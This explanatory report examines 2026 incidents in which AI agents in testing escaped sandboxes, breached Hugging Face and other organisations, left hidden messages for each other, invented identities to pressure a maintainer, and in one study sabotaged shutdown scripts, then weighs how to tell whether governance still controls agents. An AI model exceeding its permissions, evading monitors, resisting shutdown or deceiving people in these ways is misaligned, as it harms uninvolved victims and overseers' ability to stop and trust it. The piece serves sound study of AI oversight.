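Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, but the company could not name the model behind it. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tools raised an alarm about agents attacking its own research computers. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had gone public, OpenAI announced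 that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its report gives this sequence:

- **8 May:** An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the package store and fails.
- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first message there for other agents.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an internal team notices both the messages and the forbidden access.
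- **26 June:** Agents taking the ExploitGym test gain administrator control of the store.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the test and advise that there is no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After the agents' traffic has crashed the store, staff discover the takeover, shut the store down and begin blocking the routes the agents had used.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. Agents are back on the internet the next day.

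Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating.

The decision of 27 June is the most revealing. The monitoring worked, and the people on duty understood roughly what was happening, but they let the test continue. This supports the view that people failed to use the control they had. It offers less reassurance that they will use it next time, when the same staff may be looking at an alarm in the middle of an important test. As after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the first correction did not prevent the second failure.

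### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and set its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then used an open model on its own computers. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but the episode is still good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that these models help defenders.

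OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all work with the research model. It has since put two separate layers of network isolation around risky tests and extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also changing its training to make models less likely to cheat or break into systems.

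Most of the security changes are old ideas, such as isolation and independent layers of defence. OpenAI's own experiments lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that known controls would have prevented the attack. In preliminary tests, running the agents with the software and standing instructions that customers get could cut their tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. The automated reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products after an embarrassing failure, and METR and Redwood did not check them.

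The corrections did not hold completely, since an agent in training still got past one of OpenAI's network filters in September.

### Missing, misconfigured and overcome limits

A limit can fail because nobody put it in place, because somebody set it up wrongly, or because the agent defeated it. All three happened at OpenAI. The company had left out its usual filters and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning. It had given many agents the same login to the package store, so they could leave messages for each other without hacking anything. The agents also reached the internet by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about.

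Layers of protection are much weaker than they look when they share a fault, and here the shared fault was the package store. It delivered software to the agents, carried their messages and gave them a way out, so a control designed only for software delivery did not cover the other two uses.

The other breaches were smaller and failed in different ways. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI later clarified that Astra itself was not involved, as Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

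The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes three more cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In one, according to IST, another internal OpenAI model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but spent about an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left a real one open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers belonging to people uninvolved in the test. Claude had reasoned that on the real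 internet this would be a real attack and "not okay", but it then decided that its surroundings were staged and carried on. The testers had misled it, but it also resolved its doubts in the way that let it finish the task.

In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. IST counts 17 actions the testers had not authorized, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure its maintainer, who saw through this and refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but the maintainer's judgment was all that stopped the agent.

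AISI later looked for similar behaviour in a full simulation. The Next Web reported in September that, in 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tested without OpenAI's hacking filters attacked software that others relied on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but the result is evidence against assuming that more capable models will stay within the limits of a task without further effort.

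| Case | What failed | How | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Isolation and monitoring | Missing, misconfigured and overcome | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's research computers, July | Protection of administrator keys | Misconfigured, then overcome | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Block on internet access | Misconfigured | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest |
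| AISI's tests, reported in August | Barrier between agents and outsiders | Missing on purpose | In the worst case, the project's maintainer |
| OpenAI's training run, September | Network filter | Overcome | OpenAI |
| AISI's simulation, September | Developer's hacking filters | Missing on purpose | AISI, which was looking for it |

### The breaches as a normal accident

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that society should expect such incidents and even welcome them, because it learns from them. The title borrows a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought that the parts of some systems interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. He believed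 such systems will have serious accidents even if their managers do everything right. He called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first half of this description well. An engineer could have inspected the package store, the test and the credentials separately without seeing that together they gave the agents a place to meet and a way out. The attack fits the second half badly, because it came two months after their first escape attempt and OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene.

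People who call the breaches an accident often also blame the way people configured the systems, but the two explanations conflict. If the attack was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, switching on controls OpenAI already had would not have prevented it and will not prevent the next one. Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation's essay acknowledges this, but replies that society can also decide that accidents are less of a burden than rebuilding a technology from scratch. That decision is easier to defend when the people who take the risk also bear the consequences. Hugging Face's staff, who worked around the clock to clean up, might object that they bore the consequences of a risk others took.

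Preventable error explains the timeline better than Perrow's theory does. This supports the case for ordinary governance, since inspections and penalties are supposed to reduce such errors.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

The Foundation's main precedent is the Morris worm. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a program meant to measure the size of the network. It copied itself much faster than he expected. Within hours it had clogged about 6,000 computers, roughly 10% of the internet at the time. System administrators at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere, most of whom had never met, analyzed it overnight and told each other how to stop it.

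They succeeded largely because a few of them had each other's phone numbers, and everyone could see that they needed a more permanent arrangement. At a meeting five days later, officials and researchers agreed that somebody needed to be in charge. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which was officially announced about five weeks after the worm. It began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security.

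One team could not protect a growing international network. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, large parts of the world still had no response team. Building a working network of teams took some 15 years of writing standards, training staff and holding drills. The Foundation cites a study by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who found that the main difficulty was getting strangers to trust each other with sensitive information.

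This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience, because an experiment that escaped led to better defences without a ban on experiments. The history also shows how long that can take, and the Foundation doubts that we have two decades this time. OpenAI identified its models on 21 July, so the Foundation is wrong to complain that the truth about Hugging Face emerged only weeks later, in a conference talk. But it is right that the victim could not identify its attacker until the attacker's owner spoke up, and there was no CERT for agents to put the two companies in touch.

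The comparison also understates what is new. The worm used a fixed set of methods, so administrators who understood them could stop it everywhere. OpenAI's staff blocked the routes its agents had used, but the agents found another within about two days. A response team that publishes a fix for one attack will achieve less against a system that looks for a new way in.

Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the American law against computer hacking, since Morris's worm was also an experiment that escaped. One answer is that the law requires proof of intent. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and an appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter other people's computers without permission, but not that he intended the damage. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's chief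 executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. A company is legally responsible for what its employees do, but no court has yet treated an agent as an employee. A civil claim that OpenAI was careless looks much more promising, especially given the alarm of 27 June.

### The breaches as signs of loss of control

IST treats the same events as documented signs of loss of control and rates them Level 2 on its warning scale. In every case it examined, an agent acquired access or resources that nobody had authorised. IST finds the attempt to manipulate the open-source maintainer the most worrying, because the agent combined technical skill with a kind of deception that has long worked on people. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the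 last one we get.

Part of this disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. OpenAI did not lose control in the strict sense, because its models ran on its own computers throughout. It could have stopped them at any moment, and it did so soon after it understood what they were doing. But the ability to stop them was of little use while nobody knew they needed stopping, and from 8 to 20 July nobody was in practice controlling them. IST's scale is meant to register that kind of partial failure before it becomes complete.

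Some of IST's findings also support its opponents. It found that the same conditions enabled every case: some filters were off, nobody was watching in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A developer can change each of these. IST adds that the agents seemed to be pursuing their immediate task, with no broader goal.

That last point is mostly right but too simple for the Hugging Face attack. Agents with nothing to gain shared their discoveries, and some gave up their own chance of success to help what they called the collective. Nobody had given them this aim, though it is a long way from a plan to seize power. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which it had rewarded agents for cooperating through an approved tool. It is harder to fix by tightening permissions because it came from the model's training, not from how staff set up the test.

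### Tests that reached people outside them

Nearly all of these cases arose in testing or training, and some testers had deliberately removed safeguards. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent will do something similar. A travel company that rents GPT-5.6 Sol gets it with filters, standing instructions and probably an automated reviewer, all of which were missing in July.

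The breaches are better evidence of what agents would do without those safeguards. Anyone who runs a comparable model without them, such as a criminal with an open model or a developer in a hurry, should expect that the agent may attack strangers to finish a job. The breaches therefore make the safeguards look both effective and indispensable, which means they have to work every time.

It also matters whether an agent knew what it was doing. Claude had been told that nothing around it was real, and an accurate briefing and a closed connection might well have prevented its breaches. Many of the agents at Hugging Face knew that the company was real and that they had no permission to be there. A correct configuration would have kept them out that time, but they would have been just as willing to exploit another gap if they found one.

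The distinction between a test and a deployment matters very little to the people affected. Hugging Face, the owners of the 15 computers and the open-source maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test.

The direct damage was modest, partly because of who the victims were. Hugging Face is an AI company with AI-based defences, and IST points out that other organisations might have suffered more. A small clinic might never have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI would then have had no matching records to trace it. Anthropic discovered its breaches only when it searched its old test runs, so there were probably more cases than those now known.

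## Evidence that would show agents had escaped ordinary governance

The breaches of 2026 persuaded some people that ordinary governance can cope with agents and others that it is already failing. Both sides could cite the same events because neither had said beforehand what would count as failure. The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides named signs of failure that someone outside the AI companies could check.

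### Five signs of failure

If any of the four conditions that make an agent governable broke down, there would be evidence. A fifth sign concerns penalties, because most rules borrowed from vehicles, products and companies work by giving people a reason to control what they own.

| Sign of failure | What an outsider would check | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that no investigation can tie to a responsible person | Whether the police, a court or a regulator has named someone after, say, six months | Nobody publishes a count |
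| An agent that keeps running after an order to stop | The time between the order and the agent's last action | Researchers, but only in experiments |
| Harm far beyond the permissions granted | The written permissions, compared with the victim's records | AI companies and AISI, mostly in tests |
| The same failure returning after correction | Whether an incident repeats one that a company had declared fixed | Nobody compares companies |
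| Penalties on people that no longer change what agents do | Incident rates before and after a fine or the loss of a licence | Nobody, and there are hardly any penalties to study |

Ordinary failures can look like these signs. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle causes harm, people can fairly easily trace it to a fault in the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, even though we know which companies run them. Similar disputes about agents wouldn't show that agents had escaped governance. Clear harm from an agent whose owner nobody can find would be much stronger evidence.

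An agent that keeps running after an order to stop counts as evidence only if the people running it made a real attempt to stop it. If a company ignores the order, a court can deal with the company. It is more worrying if the attempt is made and fails.

A penalty worked in the case of self-driving cars. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results. Cruise then lost its licence, which they think is a big part of why it fell behind, and it was due to shut down when they wrote the essay. Penalties would appear to have failed for agents if a company lost its licence, spent heavily on better controls and still couldn't change how its agents behaved. If a company paid a fine and carried on as before, that would show only that the fine was too small.

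### Warning levels from 0 to 5

The most developed scheme for tracking loss of control is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from IST, the think tank that scored the summer's breaches. The scheme adapts a method intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, from indications, which are documented evidence that they have occurred.

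Seven indicators have been proposed: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, drift in behaviour over time, and goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation). In one experiment on goal misgeneralization, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it could collect a coin by running to the right. When they moved the coin to the middle of the level, the agent ignored it and kept running right.

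The scheme then sorts the evidence into levels:

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses; two or more indicators in the same system |
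| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally broken, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

IST's chart also marks a threshold beyond which people can't return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that agents may already be in wide use by the time Level 4 is reached, and may act too fast for people to contain them. In February, they took no position on which level had been reached.

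IST put the summer's breaches at Level 2 because they reached real systems and all involved unauthorised acquisition of resources, but its own findings could support other scores. It found two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, and the presence of two is one of the marks of Level 3. It found three, a mark of Level 4, in AISI's most serious case, where an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. Someone could also argue for Level 1, because all the cases began in controlled tests. It is unclear from the chart whether a case has to meet every condition for a level or only one. Careful readers could therefore place the same events anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4, which makes the scale a poor test of whether agents have escaped ordinary governance.

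The levels also mostly track how often and how badly AI systems misbehave, rather than whether people can still govern them. A case could show three indicators and reach Level 4 even if the police identified the agent's owner within a day and a court fined him within a month. Only Level 5 and the threshold directly concern whether corrections still work.

Definitions of loss of control vary just as widely. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when there is no clear way to regain control. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review written with Claude's help, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas. None of the known breaches of 2026 meets their definition. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 uses a much broader one. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues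 describe it, a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope could count, which would include the assistant that altered a gym's booking system. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* avoids an all-or-nothing definition by distinguishing deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

### Tests of self-replication

If an agent copied itself onto computers its owner didn't control, switching off the original machine wouldn't stop it, and investigators might find nobody responsible for the copies. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say their optimism about accidents could prove wrong if an agent "escapes" and copies itself, though they class this as a misalignment risk and consider it speculative.

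The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the skills an agent would need to replicate itself. Its RepliBench benchmark covers obtaining money and computing power, copying a model onto new computers and keeping access to them. The tests run in a sandbox and, where possible, use simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers. Success on simplified tests of self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI found that the leading models of late 2025 were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep access. It thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. These results are about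 a year old, and models have improved considerably since.

The UK AI Security Institute tests the component tasks of replication separately, so it treats failure as better evidence than success. A model that can't do every task probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together. Scores on the separate tasks could also make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose replication took four steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each. If the steps were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6^4), but with ten independent attempts it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

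AISI found that some models can deliberately underperform in controlled settings when told to, so a low test score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

### Why events count for more than test results

A capability becomes a loss of control only if a model also uses it without being asked, succeeds against real services and avoids being stopped. A test usually leaves at least one of these conditions unresolved, but a real-world incident shows whether all three were met in that case.

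Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, warned models that their computing environment might shut down before they finished a task. In early trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it in every model. This is good evidence that a model may disable an off switch within its reach, but not that it could keep running after an operator cut the power or revoked its credentials.

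In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that tests can't reveal a loss of control while it is happening and may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use. They propose searching public sources for real incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Shaffer Shane works, now runs an observatory that does this. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026.

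That number is hard to interpret. The observatory relies on people noticing incidents, realising that they matter and posting about them on X, so it expects its figures to be too low. Most of this year's reports came from software developers. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list would probably never have known what to report. But "loss of control" here includes fairly minor cases where an agent did something its user didn't intend. The total will also rise as more people use agents, even if each agent becomes safer. A rate per million agent tasks would be more informative, but only the AI companies have the data to calculate it.

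### A worked example of changing one's mind

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an event should change someone's opinion. The probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a civil servant thinks there is a 20% chance that ordinary governance is failing, in the sense that it can no longer keep agents traceable, stoppable and within limits. An agent then breaks into a company, and investigators trace it and stop it. She thinks such a breach had a probability of 0.6 if governance is failing and 0.4 if it is holding. Her new estimate is:

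(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%

Her opinion changes only slightly because breaches happen under decent governance too. Now suppose she starts again at 20%, but this time copies of an agent run for months and nobody can find anyone answerable for them. She gives this a probability of 0.3 if governance is failing and 0.01 if it is holding:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.06 / 0.068, or about 88%

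The second event is less likely than the traced breach even if governance is failing, but it is much stronger evidence of failure. It is 30 times more likely if governance is failing than if it is holding, while the traced breach is only 1.5 times more likely.

By the same reasoning, many test results should barely change anyone's opinion. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the two camps wrote together, both sides thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. High scores would therefore do little to show which side is right. If the civil servant thought such a score had a 90% chance of occurring when governance is failing and an 80% chance when it is holding, seeing one would raise her probability that governance is failing from 20% to only 22%.

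Six traced breaches, each 1.5 times as likely if governance had failed as if it had not, would raise a 20% estimate of failure to 74% if they were independent. But if all six had the same cause, they would count for little more than one breach, which would raise the estimate only to 27%. The cases IST examined did share the same enabling conditions, so the estimate after a run of breaches like those of 2026 should be much closer to 27% than to 74%.

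### The record so far

The clearest sign in the record is that agents acted far beyond what anyone had permitted. Agents assigned to solve test problems broke into other organisations' systems. The damage was modest, though, so the evidence of serious harm is weaker.

Failures have also recurred after correction. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days of its July repairs, and another agent got past a network filter in September. The gaps were different, so OpenAI could argue that each repair held. An outsider would reasonably reply that the problem OpenAI needed to fix was agents getting out, which had happened again.

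Investigators have been able to name a responsible company in the known cases, but in the Hugging Face attack they needed OpenAI's help to do so. A less cooperative owner might have remained unknown. IST still lists the full number of affected organisations as an open question.

No publicly known agent has kept running after the people in charge seriously tried to shut it down. The effect of penalties is largely untested. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the breaches, which suggests public pressure still affects companies, but it is too early to tell how much this has changed their agents' behaviour.

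This record is much more like the civil servant's traced breach than like her untraceable copies. It justifies more concern than people had at the start of 2026, particularly about corrections, but it doesn't show that agents have escaped ordinary governance.

### When successful concealment looks like good governance

All of this evidence depends on people finding out what agents do. An agent that hid every violation would leave the same record as one that never committed any. IST lists strategic concealment as a mark of Level 4, but observers can record concealment only when it at least partly fails.

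A year without reported breaches is therefore more reassuring when monitoring is better. Suppose the civil servant again starts with a 20% estimate that governance is failing, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a quiet year if governance is holding. If monitoring is poor, she might give a quiet year a 40% chance even if governance is failing, so seeing one would lower her estimate only to 17%. If good monitoring reduced that 40% to 5%, a quiet year would lower her estimate to about 2%.

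Companies could test their monitoring by planting violations and counting how many it catches. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see how many the staff miss. If monitors caught 95 of 100 planted violations, a month with no other violations detected would be fairly reassuring. Published results from such tests would also show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right to treat deception as an engineering problem. But monitors that do well on these tests might still miss violations subtler than those the test designers, whether people or models, can devise.

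Another method estimates how many incidents went undetected by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a company's own review finds 50 incidents, outside researchers find 40, and ten appear on both lists. The researchers found a fifth of the company's incidents, so if they found about a fifth of all incidents, the total would be around 200. The two searches found 80 between them, which would leave about 120 undetected. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method works only if the searches are independent, and it would miss agents that could hide from both.

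### When every failure becomes an accident

Defenders of ordinary governance can also explain away visible failures. After any breach, they can say that the governance was sound but somebody misconfigured a network, ignored an alarm or failed to enforce a rule.

In the worked example, relabelling means changing a probability after the event. The civil servant thought that months of untraceable copies had only a 1% chance under working governance. If a colleague says afterwards that such accidents are bound to happen and raises that figure to 20%, the estimated probability that agents have escaped ordinary governance rises only from 20% to 27%. The worst event in the example would then be no stronger evidence than a routine breach.

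Some failures are accidents, as OpenAI's missing controls show. Calling a failure an accident implies a prediction that can be tested. If agents escaped because a network was badly configured, they should stop escaping once someone fixes the configuration. The explanation becomes less believable each time the failure recurs, and a new excuse each time is another reason to doubt it.

Critics can also shield their view from contrary evidence by treating every blocked attack as proof of an agent's bad intentions and every quiet year as proof that agents are hiding. The AI Futures Project expects outside controls to fail only later, so success with today's agents can't count against its view. This position is consistent, but only more capable agents can provide evidence against it.

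### What each side says would change its mind

Narayanan and Kapoor name several tests of their view, besides their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The most important is whether companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The Asterisk essay defines this roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply, and accepts that if it arrives by then, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier statement that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track", because very fast adoption in consequential tasks could leave regulators too little time to act.

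A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan has also said a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. That period is almost over, and it is debatable whether today's agents qualify.

Most of these tests concern how capable AI becomes or how fast it spreads. The one most relevant to governance is from September 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor accepted how AI companies respond to public pressure as a test of their framework. They gave no deadline and didn't define how much change would be enough.

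The AI Futures Project has given more specific dates. In 2025 it forecast self-improving AI within two to ten years, which means by 2035, and in the Asterisk essay three of its members gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. If neither had arrived by the end of 2035, they would have good reason to reconsider. But they haven't said what record of successful control over highly capable agents would persuade them that outside limits can last.

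Both sides could fill these gaps now. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that their case has failed if an agent runs for 90 days after its owner and the authorities have tried to stop it, whatever the cause. The AI Futures Project could agree to give outside controls more credit if agents with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking are widely used for three years without any of the five signs, and monitors catch at least 90% of planted violations over that time. The two camps said in November 2025 that they were working together on metrics to distinguish their predicted futures, and they could negotiate the numbers as part of that work. They would also need a judge that neither side employs, with access to the AI companies' records.
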